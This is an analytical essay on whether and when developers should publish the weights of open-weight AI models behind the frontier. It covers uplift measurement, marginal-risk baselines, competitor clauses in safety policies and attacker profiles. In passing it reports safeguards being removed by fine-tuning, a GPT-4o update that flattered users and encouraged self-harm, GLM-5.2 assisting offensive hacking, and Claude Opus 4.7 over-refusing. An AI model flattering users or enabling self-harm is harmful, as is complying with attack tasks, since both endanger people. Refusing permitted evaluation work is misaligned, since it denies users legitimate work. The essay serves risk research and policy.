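# Dangerous capability in AI models behind the frontier, and what it means for release decisions

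## Why a model need not lead the field to be dangerous

A trained AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to what a user types. The developer of a closed model keeps this file on its own servers and lets people use the model through a website or an API, the connection that other software uses. The developer of an open-weight model puts the file online for anyone to download, run and modify. "Open-weight" is a narrower label than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers who describe a release as open withhold the training data and the code. Nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without those, but the weights alone are enough to repurpose it.

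The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time, most of which are now closed. Open-weight models, which people can download, trail them by six months to a year, according to an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). A trailing model is often safer to publish than a leading one, but it may still be dangerous, because a person who wants help with a crime only needs a model good enough for that crime. It is hard to tell when an open-weight model has become good enough, and to decide what its developer should do about it.

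### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The company that runs a closed model can still update the filters that screen requests and answers after launch, watch for patterns of misuse, ban accounts or shut the system down. Zhang notes that the developer loses all of these options once the weights are public.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between closed and open-weight models with two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main repository for such files. If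 a similar flaw had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have taken down its own copy but not the copies people had already downloaded.

Filters and other safeguards outside an open-weight model are either missing from the download or included as extras that the user can switch off. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, acknowledges this in the risk policy it published in December 2026. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026), the company will test without its server-side protections every model it may release openly.

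Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers more protection, because the refusals are part of the weights and stay when the weights are copied. But fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples the user chooses, can remove them. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. They write that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can at best make this harder. Licences are weaker still. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues recount allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes.

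Wrongly publishing a model's weights is therefore harder to correct than wrongly withholding them, because a developer cannot recall weights once they are public. A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, and Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) points out that a model too risky to open today may become less risky as the world around it changes. Withholding does limit outside safety research. Researchers could do independent safety work on DeepSeek's R1 because they had its weights, which they would not have for a withheld model.

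### Uplift, and where a threshold gets its height

How much the loss of control matters depends on how much the model helps. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. To measure it, a researcher gives one group of people a task with the usual resources, such as a search engine and technical documentation, and gives another group the model as well. (The task has to be a harmless stand-in, for obvious reasons.) The uplift ratio is then

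U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it.

A ratio of 1 means that the model added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. If people can do the task only with the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues say this case needs the closest scrutiny, since the model has given people a dangerous ability they lacked. They also ask for a third condition in which the model works alone, to find out whether the person contributed anything.

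The ratio does not show when to worry, though. A novice whose chance of success rises from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 has a fivefold uplift but will still almost certainly fail. A trained chemist who goes from 40% to 80% is much more alarming, even though the uplift is only twofold. For a release decision, it is more useful to consider an uplift threshold, which is the level of capability at which a model gives a specific kind of actor enough help to make a specific serious harm feasible.

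*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, pictures the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor as a gate at the top of a ladder. The actor already has some rungs (money, training, equipment), and the model may add others. A model can explain uranium enrichment to anybody, but it cannot supply centrifuges, so an amateur remains about as far from a bomb as before. A state that has the centrifuges but lacks some of the expertise could get real help from the same explanation. If an existing tool, such as a textbook, already supplies a rung, the model adds nothing by supplying it again.

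So the height of a threshold depends on who is acting, what harm they are attempting and what they could use instead. Developers vary in how clearly they specify these things. Zhang collected the descriptions of actors in twelve companies' safety policies as of April 2026. Magic, a small AI developer, was unusually specific about cyberattacks, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Amazon wrote of "a non-subject matter expert" for chemical and biological weapons, and several companies, including Nvidia, described no actor at all. OpenAI's wording does account for the alternatives, since its test is whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help they would not otherwise have had.

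### Distance from the leader and distance from the task

A model can be well behind the best models and still be capable enough for a harmful task, because misuse depends on what the task requires rather than on the model's rank. For example, Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The people who make it presumably care less about having the best image generator than about having one they can alter and run unobserved.

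A model can fall further behind the frontier while getting closer to being dangerous, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model's hacking skill is measured in points, and a model with 60 points would let a small criminal gang break into a regional hospital's network using tools the gang already owns. The best closed model reaches 60 in month 0 and then gains 4 points a month. The best open-weight model is at 45 in month 0 and gains 3 points a month.

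| Month | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap between the two | Open-weight model against the threshold of 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 15 below |
| 5 | 80 | 60 | 20 | level |
| 10 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 15 above |

The hospital has gone from fairly safe to exposed, even though open-weight developers appear to be losing ground, both in the gap and in the lag. The lag is the time an open-weight model takes to reach a level that a closed one has reached, and it grows from five months at 60 points to a little over six at 75. If F is the frontier model's score, O the open-weight model's score and T the threshold, the gap is F − O, but the danger depends on O − T. This margin over the threshold grows whenever O rises, regardless of F, so the danger can increase even while F rises faster than O and the gap widens.

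Between month 0 and month 5, only closed models are good enough for the break-in, and their developers can still filter and monitor use and ban users, though imperfectly. The hospital therefore has at most five months of preparation time, the period in which defenders can act on a known capability before it becomes freely downloadable. If the frontier developer tells nobody about the new capability until month 3, the lag is still five months, but the preparation time is two.

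The frontier still matters to the hospital because T can change. If the hospital's security staff use the better closed model to find and repair weaknesses, the gang may need 70 points instead of 60, and the open-weight model will not reach 70 until some time in month 8. In this case, a stronger frontier model makes the hospital safer only if somebody does the repairs.

Part of the security field seems to have reached something like month 5 in the summer of 2026. XBOW, a company that uses AI to probe software for security holes, tested models between January and July for its *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026), concentrating on the strongest in various price categories. Its head of AI, Albert Ziegler, discussed the results in August in CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*. He said of open models and other runners-up that "they are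 crossing a certain threshold", past which they give net value at a lower price. He did not think they were catching up with the frontier as such.

Ziegler's remark covers closed models in the middle of the market, such as xAI's Grok 4.5, as well as open-weight ones, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Ziegler's threshold is about value for money and isn't tied to a particular actor or harm, so the remark does not establish that models have crossed any uplift threshold in the stricter sense. It is, however, a firsthand account of the same pattern. Ziegler said that half a year earlier, an open model on a long and complex task "would just get lost".

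A cheaper model can be dangerous even if it fails more often, because an attacker can afford to run it more times. Suppose a leading model breaks into a given system in half of its attempts, and a model at a tenth of the price succeeds in one attempt in ten. For the price of one attempt with the leading model, an attacker can make ten with the cheaper one, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, compared with 50% for the leading model's single attempt. (This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can tell when one has worked, which is often easy in hacking.) Repetition doesn't help if a model always gets lost halfway, because its success rate is zero. A modest gain in reliability, from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding, can therefore make the danger seem to appear suddenly.

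Real discounts may be smaller than tenfold. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put GLM-5.2's running costs at roughly half those of the leading American models it rivalled. At half the price, an attacker gets two attempts for the price of one, and the cheaper model would have to succeed about 29% of the time on each attempt to match the leader's 50%.

Some release rules nonetheless start with how a model ranks against others. DeepSeek's December policy sorts each unreleased model into one of three tiers, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company does this separately for each area of risk, such as cyberattacks. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the tiers. DeepSeek may publish a model weaker than the strongest existing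 open-weight model once it passes the applicable safety assessment. A model that equals or beats the strongest open-weight model, but falls short of the frontier, needs further analysis, mitigation and a committee's approval. A model at the frontier needs evidence that it is far enough below the company's red lines.

On the invented timeline, this rule does fairly well in month 5, when the first open-weight model to reach 60 points would fall in the middle tier and get closer scrutiny. By month 10, a new model with 70 points would fall in the lowest tier, even though it scores ten points more than the gang needs. DeepSeek could reply, perhaps rightly, that the new model changes little because a 75-point model is already free to download. But when Thinking Machines Lab faced the same question in July 2026 over its own trailing model, Inkling, it called a finding that a model does not advance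 the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling might make an existing harmful capability easier to use.

### What a model shows and what its weights could yield

The scores in the timeline measure shown capability, which is what models can do as their developers shipped them. Latent capability is what a released model could do after further training or with better tools. Anyone with the skill and the computing power can try to find it in an open-weight model. Vaccaro and colleagues list fine-tuning, added tools and extra computing at the time of use among the things most likely to increase uplift, and the developer of a closed model can limit all three.

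In the timeline, the open-weight model of month 3 has 54 points and looks safe to publish. If somebody then trains it up by 6 points, the gang has what it needs without any new release, so the developer was in effect deciding in month 3 whether to publish a 60-point model. For this reason, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and assessed the result, as it describes in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. Such gains vary in size but can be large. The model card for *GLM-5.3* attributes all of the model's improvement over GLM-5.2, including more than doubled scores at exploiting software flaws, to post-training, the training that a developer applies to a finished base model.

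People who agree on all of this still disagree about whether to publish a trailing model. Some think a developer should compare the release with what people can already get. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model that merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. Others think developers should withhold any model above a fixed level of danger, whatever else is available, because nobody can take the weights back. A third group would release the models and focus on strengthening defences, arguing that defenders need capable models too.

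## The view that a release should be compared with what is already available

Withholding a model prevents only the harm that its release would add. If a criminal gang can already download a model good enough for its next break-in, a developer that withholds an equally good one does not protect the victim, and it deprives researchers, small companies and security teams of something useful. People who hold this view therefore ask about a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that from models and tools already available.

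Comparisons of this kind are common outside AI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The paper also points out that marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk. Nobody can say with much confidence how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is in a given year, because catastrophes are rare and depend on many factors besides the model. Testing whether one model answers virology questions better than another is far easier.

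### From a threat to an added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the comparison into a procedure with six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. List the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
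5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to sexual images of real people, altered without their consent, and judged the marginal risk considerable. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with simpler techniques. The main defence was getting platforms to remove the images. Open-weight image generators made the problem much worse, because people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person and share the result with others who had no technical skill. Many of the generators could run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop the general models from spreading, but they thought a crackdown on versions tailored for abuse could work.

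Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite verdict on automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders could run the same tools on their own systems first. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open-weight models, and they judged the marginal risk low. They explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Models have since become so much better at hacking that the verdict is out of date, but anyone revising it can see which steps to redo.

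Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. An incomplete analysis could still be right about the danger, but it did not show by itself that open-weight models had increased it. This helps explain why researchers kept arguing without addressing each other's claims. One group showed that a language model would give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and another replied, also correctly, that the information was already on the internet.

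Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is not a complete rule for release decisions. It offers no way to weigh added risk against added benefit, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### The idea in American guidance

The US government took up the idea in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported to the president on powerful models with widely available weights. The report defines a risk as marginal only if it is greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies (such as search engines) or less powerful AI, and additional to the risk from weights already public. Most of those who commented on the NTIA's plans favoured this approach, including Meta, which was publishing its models' weights, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on biological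 threats. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government watch for emerging risks but not restrict the open-weight models then available.

In its report, the NTIA warned that its approach does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist. It also noted that researchers mostly study models after release, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may emerge only after its weights are public.

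The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance for American industry, also moved toward this view. After it published draft guidelines on misuse in July 2024, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy urged it to base deployment decisions on marginal risk. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists a clearer emphasis on marginal risk among the changes in the second draft. That draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), recommends that developers assess each threat against the tools that malicious actors already have, including existing models. It also suggests leaving a margin of safety, which should be larger where the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain.

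### How OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss

When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss in August 2025, it put more emphasis on "differential harm", meaning the change relative to existing technologies, than it had in earlier releases, because it could do so little once the weights were out. It fine-tuned a version of gpt-oss for maximum danger and compared it with both closed and open-weight models.

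The closed model was a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety policy, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by a point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. The open-weight models were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally slightly stronger than these models in biology. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it was about level with o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points ahead of R1-0528. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and said that the findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

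The comparisons were somewhat biased in both directions. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over what those models could do if fine-tuned. It also used the unrestricted o3 to represent what an attacker might get from the public version, and called this an upper bound. A real attacker would probably get less from o3, so this comparison probably understated how much gpt-oss added.

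The comparison with o3 also helped OpenAI judge the model against a fixed threshold. Because o3 was below High, a model no better than o3 was probably below High too, whatever else people could download. OpenAI was therefore not relying only on what its rivals had released, and the decision does not show that it would have published a model above the threshold because somebody else had already done so.

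### Clauses about what rivals have released

Some developers' written policies allow for lower safety standards after a rival's release. Williams and colleagues found that, of thirteen organisations' safety frameworks published by October 2025, at least six referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. The table shows the frameworks as of that date, but companies revise them often. Google DeepMind had removed a sentence of this kind the month before.

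| Company and version | What the text provided |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It would then press the US government to regulate. |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable ones. It would do so only if overall risk did not rise meaningfully, would announce the change, and would stay more protective than the rival. |
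| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It might adjust security levels for a model whose capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considered what a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models. |
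| Amazon, February 2025 | It looked for material uplift beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

The first three texts allow a company to loosen protections it would otherwise require. The other three make the comparison part of deciding whether a model is dangerous at all. In both cases, an open-weight model is a convenient comparison for the company, because it has few durable safeguards and remains available permanently. A trailing model that crosses a threshold could therefore lead to weaker safeguards on the closed models ahead of it.

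Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the risk would be small in such a case. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could establish this, since it would have to measure a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from outside. That problem is less serious when the competitor's model is open-weight, because anyone can download and test it. Their other doubts still apply. Criminals who don't know about an obscure model, or find it hard to set up, may benefit when a better-known company relaxes its rules. Criminals may also get further by using two models with different strengths than by using either alone.

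Meta's wording has the stranger consequence that if two models could each make the same attack possible, neither would count as critical, because for each model, the attack would still occur without that one. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem with a worker who has had jobs at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single mine was necessary for the worker to fall ill, but courts in some jurisdictions hold all five liable.

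### Less scrutiny for models further behind

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai in November 2026, uses this comparison to decide how much checking a model needs. An open-weight model that exceeds the closed frontier would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. A model that matches the frontier would go through standard tests. For a model well below the frontier, simplified evaluation and self-governance by the developer community would be enough.

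The practical case for this is that testing is expensive and most open-weight models are too weak to worry about. But in the hospital example, the open-weight model of month 10 is more than good enough for the gang, even though it is 25 points behind the best closed model. If "well below the frontier" covers a gap of 25 points, that model gets the simplified evaluation.

The framework has protections that do not depend on a model's rank. It calls for suspending any release that crosses a red line, and it recommends treating open-weight models as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones. It also recommends that developers judge a model by what a well-resourced group could extract from its weights. These protections only help if someone tests the model thoroughly enough to notice that it has crossed a line, and the framework calls for the least testing on trailing models.

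### Ten small steps over a threshold

The main objection to marginal-risk analysis is that the baseline moves. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 31 points on the hacking scale, and the gang still needs 60. Ten developers then publish models, each three points better than the last. Each developer considers an increase of up to four points negligible, but the tenth model scores 61.

| Release | Score | Added to the best open-weight model | Added since the start | Position against the threshold of 60 |
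| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 31 | – | – | 29 below |
| 1 | 34 | 3 | 3 | 26 below |
| 6 | 49 | 3 | 18 | 11 below |
| 7 | 52 | 3 | 21 | 8 below |
| 9 | 58 | 3 | 27 | 2 below |
| 10 | 61 | 3 | 30 | 1 above |

Every developer can truthfully report that its model made almost no difference, yet the gang can now break into the hospital. Steps of this size are realistic. The lead of 3 to 5 points that gpt-oss had over R1-0528 in biology was measured on a different scale, but a developer can reasonably call an increase like that marginal.

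The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially. Whether it does depends on how a developer defines a negligible increase. If each release may add at most d to a starting risk of R₀, the total after n releases is at most R₀ + nd, which grows linearly. If each release may instead raise the existing risk by a proportion p, the limit is R₀(1 + p)ⁿ, which grows exponentially. With p at 10%, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6, and twenty by 6.7.

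*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, though for a different reason: 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. Doing so would also rule out the exponential version. It would not help in the hospital example, where three points per release is already an absolute increase.

A defender of marginal analysis can answer that points don't measure harm. The tenth release takes the gang from failure to success, so its marginal risk is large, and a developer that asked what its model newly allowed people to do would withhold it. This is a good answer if the threshold is sharp and the developer knows where it is, but often neither is true. If evaluators can only say that the gang needs somewhere between 50 and 70 points, no single release looks decisive. And if each release raises the yearly chance of a successful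 attack by one percentage point, there is no obvious place to stop, even though ten releases by different developers raise the chance by ten percentage points.

The online forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects more bluntly. It imagines a virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, which the existence of other careless laboratories would hardly excuse. But marginal analysis, done properly, also counts against this laboratory. Adding a second such laboratory raises the monthly risk from 1% to 1.99%, because each can have an accident independently of the other. A second downloadable model with the same abilities as the first may add much less to the risk of a break-in, because the gang needs only one. The laboratory is a better analogy for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad health advice, and Williams and colleagues expect those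 to rise when another company lowers its safeguards.

### Which baseline to use

How much capability a release adds depends on what counts as already available. Suppose a new open-weight model scores 58 points, the best existing open-weight model scores 55, the best closed model scores 80, and a gang with a search engine and ordinary hacking tools can manage the equivalent of 20. The new model adds 3 points to the best open-weight model, 38 to what the gang can already do, and nothing to the best closed model. A developer that wants to publish can choose the comparison that makes the increase look smallest. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently say whether they compare a model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already released. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still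 describes developers' baselines as inconsistent, and warns that a shifting baseline can hide a rise in absolute risk.

The availability of a closed model is the weakest justification for an open release. It matters only to the extent that attackers can get past the closed model's safeguards. They may be able to do so to a large extent, and Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that closed models are safe. But if the company later tightens those safeguards or withdraws the model, the comparison that justified the open release no longer holds.

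To find out what withholding a new open-weight model would achieve, a developer should compare it with the open-weight models already available, fine-tuning the old models as hard as the new one to make the comparison fair. But nobody can recall released weights, so this baseline can only rise, which allows danger to build up through the ten small steps. A comparison with no AI at all would make the 38-point rise in overall danger clear, but it would not show whether withholding this particular model would help. A developer therefore needs both comparisons, the first to estimate the effect of its own decision and the second to notice when the total danger has become too great.

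Developers may also be tempted to compare a release with models that do not exist yet, because they expect a rival to publish something similar soon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that this could lead each company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

### A fixed date or a shared budget

Supporters of marginal analysis can accept the arithmetic of the ten releases and still keep the method if they fix the baseline to a date. Every developer would then compare its model with the tools available in, say, 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes static historical standards like this as one of two approaches developers choose between; the other is marginal-risk assessment. In the table, using a fixed baseline means looking at the points added since the start instead of those added by the latest release.

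A cumulative budget goes further and limits the total increase. If open-weight models may add no more than 20 points to the starting level, the first six releases pass. The seventh, at 52 points, does not, so the best open-weight model stays at 49. That leaves a margin of 11 points for fine-tuning and measurement errors.

The hard part is getting developers to share a budget. The seventh developer has done only what the first six did, and may be in a different country from all of them. If it publishes anyway, the rule forbids every later model at 52 points, although withholding those would achieve little. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes the milder request that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the right threshold for release. This is easier to agree to, but it sets no limit on the total.

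A fixed baseline also goes out of date as defences change. The budget becomes too strict if hospitals repair the weaknesses that a 60-point model could exploit, and it may become too generous if they connect more equipment to the internet. Somebody would have to update the baseline, which would bring back some of the discretion that the fixed date was meant to remove.

A developer that adopted such a budget would also give up much of the original argument. With a starting level of 31 and an allowance of 20 points, the ceiling is 51, however many stronger models people can already download. That is the kind of fixed limit on danger favored by people who would withhold models above a set level.

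## The view that models above a fixed danger level should be withheld

A developer with a fixed limit withholds a model's weights if the model would enable someone to do something too dangerous, even if people can already download a similar model. The limit still has to take account of uplift, because there is no point in withholding a model for providing information that is already in textbooks. But this uplift is measured against search engines, books and other conventional tools, so the limit stays the same when a rival releases a dangerous model. Marginal risk, by contrast, falls each time someone else releases a stronger model.

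People who hold this view argue that the harm to a victim depends on what the attacker can do, and that a developer can't take back released weights if it has misjudged what attackers can do with them. They think it was a mistake to release the dangerous models that are already public, and that one developer's mistake doesn't justify another developer doing the same.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes this position. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with potential for misuse, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often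 that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found that GLM-5.2 would help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. But better refusals would not have made the weights safe to publish, because users can remove the refusals. A limit for open-weight models therefore has to apply to what a model can do without refusals.

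### Keeping dangerous models from people who cannot be deterred

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for this view on national security grounds. They think powerful states can deter each other, because each could sabotage a rival's most threatening AI projects. Terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do.

Hendrycks and colleagues borrow three kinds of control from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track AI chips, developers would protect their weights from theft, and companies would filter requests and check who their customers are. A developer that publishes its weights gives up the last two. Publishing them also weakens the control on chips, because training a leading model takes a vast number of chips but running it takes far fewer. Someone who only wants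 instructions for a weapon and some help when an experiment fails would need very little computing power.

For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing weights that could help with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them. They propose an international agreement not to release models above certain levels of capability, such as that of an expert virologist. They expect rivals to see the value of such an agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they cooperated on controlling weapons while remaining enemies.

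They don't expect such controls to work forever. The aim is to give governments time to protect infrastructure, stockpile protective equipment and prepare in other ways. The delay is worth much less if governments do nothing with it.

The virologist standard is also too vague for a developer to apply. Zhang notes that in OpenAI's tests of August 2025, the best models at troubleshooting biology experiments, some of them open-weight, came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. If the standard covers only troubleshooting, open-weight models had almost reached the proposed red line within months of its publication, but they were far from it if the standard includes the laboratory work a virologist can also do. A usable threshold has to specify who the attacker is, what they are trying to do and which parts of that task the model would help with.

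### Choosing the attacker

Zhang proposes describing the attacker before testing begins, using six attributes with four or five tiers each. The two worked examples are a radicalised graduate researcher interested in biological weapons and a five-person criminal group that hacks for money.

| Attribute | Range of tiers | Graduate researcher | Criminal group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill with AI | From writing prompts to making technical breakthroughs | Can run a model independently | Builds tools around models |
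| Knowledge of the field | From none to mastery | Some specific expertise | Knows the concepts and can follow protocols |
| Organisation | From one person or a small cluster to an institution of 100 or more | Works alone | A few people with an informal leader |
| Facilities | From publicly available resources to large, permanent facilities | Shared university laboratory | Dedicated infrastructure |
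| Money | From under $1,000 to over $10 million | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | From under a day to over six months | One to six months | One day to a week |

The researcher and the criminal group need different tests, though a safety policy might call both "moderately capable actors". The researcher already knows the biology, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps people with doctorates to plan and organise the work. The criminal group knows too little about its target, so the test should measure how much the model speeds up research on the target over several sessions.

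Zhang based the budget tiers on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, while the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme. Models tend to do better at hacking when testers pay for more computing, so a developer that spends little on testing may underestimate what a well-funded gang could do.

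Placing an attacker in a tier still takes judgment. Zhang puts the researcher in the tier for people who can run their own models, but describes them as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots. The choice of tier matters less for an open-weight model, because even an attacker with no technical skill can download a version whose safeguards someone else has removed.

### Breaking the harm into steps

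An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so help is most dangerous at the step where attackers usually get stuck. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an attacker has a 90%, 80%, 10% and 50% chance of completing them. If the chances are independent, the whole attack succeeds 3.6% of the time. A model that makes the first step certain raises this to only 4%, but one that raises the chance of completing the third step from 10% to 40% raises it to 14.4%. If the third step is impossible because the attacker can't get the material, neither kind of help makes any difference.

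Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Amazon, applied this approach in an experiment on a frontier model before its release. They describe it in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

The study's 527 participants knew a little about the relevant science. For biology, they needed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics, but could not have finished a degree in the field. Each participant wrote a plan for an attack in a prepared scenario. In three of the areas, the attacker was a lone man with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear scenario, a smuggler with $75,000 wanted to obtain and move nuclear material.

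One group wrote its plans with a search engine on the first day and revised them with the model on the second. Another had only the search engine, and a third had the model from the start. This let Gupta and colleagues measure whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them improve an existing one. Experts who did not know which plans had involved the model then scored each step on criteria such as accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

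An improvement counted as material uplift only if, in both comparisons, it was statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of measures and amounted to at least 10% of the scale. The model would be judged to have crossed the overall threshold only if it also gave expert-level instruction often enough and the plans' estimated chances of success exceeded levels based on the success rate of real attacks.

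Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. However, experts rated the model's teaching as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases they judged, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological, all above the study's cut-off of 10%. In three of the four areas, then, the model often taught like an expert, but Gupta and colleagues could not confirm that people planned materially better with it than with a search engine. A red line drawn at expert-level instruction would have stopped the model in every area. (Nobody carried out the plans, of course, so the chances of success are the experts' estimates.)

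Amazon responded by training the model not to give the kinds of help that had caused the radiological uplift and by updating its content filter. The model was below the thresholds in a second round of testing. These measures would not be enough for an open-weight release, because users might undo both. The developer would have to repeat the test on a version with the refusals removed, much as OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before deciding to publish it.

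### Setting the level and the margin

Gupta and colleagues' rule calls for action only when the evidence of danger is strong. Suppose a study finds that a model improves plans by 6 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 15. The improvement is not statistically significant, so the model passes. But a gain of 15 points remains plausible. If the developer instead had to show that the gain was below 10 points, it could not publish the model.

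There is a good case for this second, stricter rule if publication is irreversible, but strong models may never satisfy it. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. If tests can't rule out such risks, most decisions will depend on who bears the burden of proof, and the exact threshold will hardly matter.

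Whether a model crosses the danger level also depends on the attacker. Zhang's graduate researcher has too much training to have taken part in Gupta and colleagues' study, so a pass in that study is weak evidence about how much the model could help someone like that. A developer needs a threshold for each attacker it is worried about, and has to withhold the weights if the model crosses any threshold.

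The margin then covers what the tests may have missed. If the gang in the hospital example needs somewhere between 50 and 70 points, a cautious developer starts from 50, subtracts 6 for gains from later fine-tuning and 3 for errors in its own tests, and withholds any model above 41. If the gang really needs 70, this developer will withhold many harmless models.

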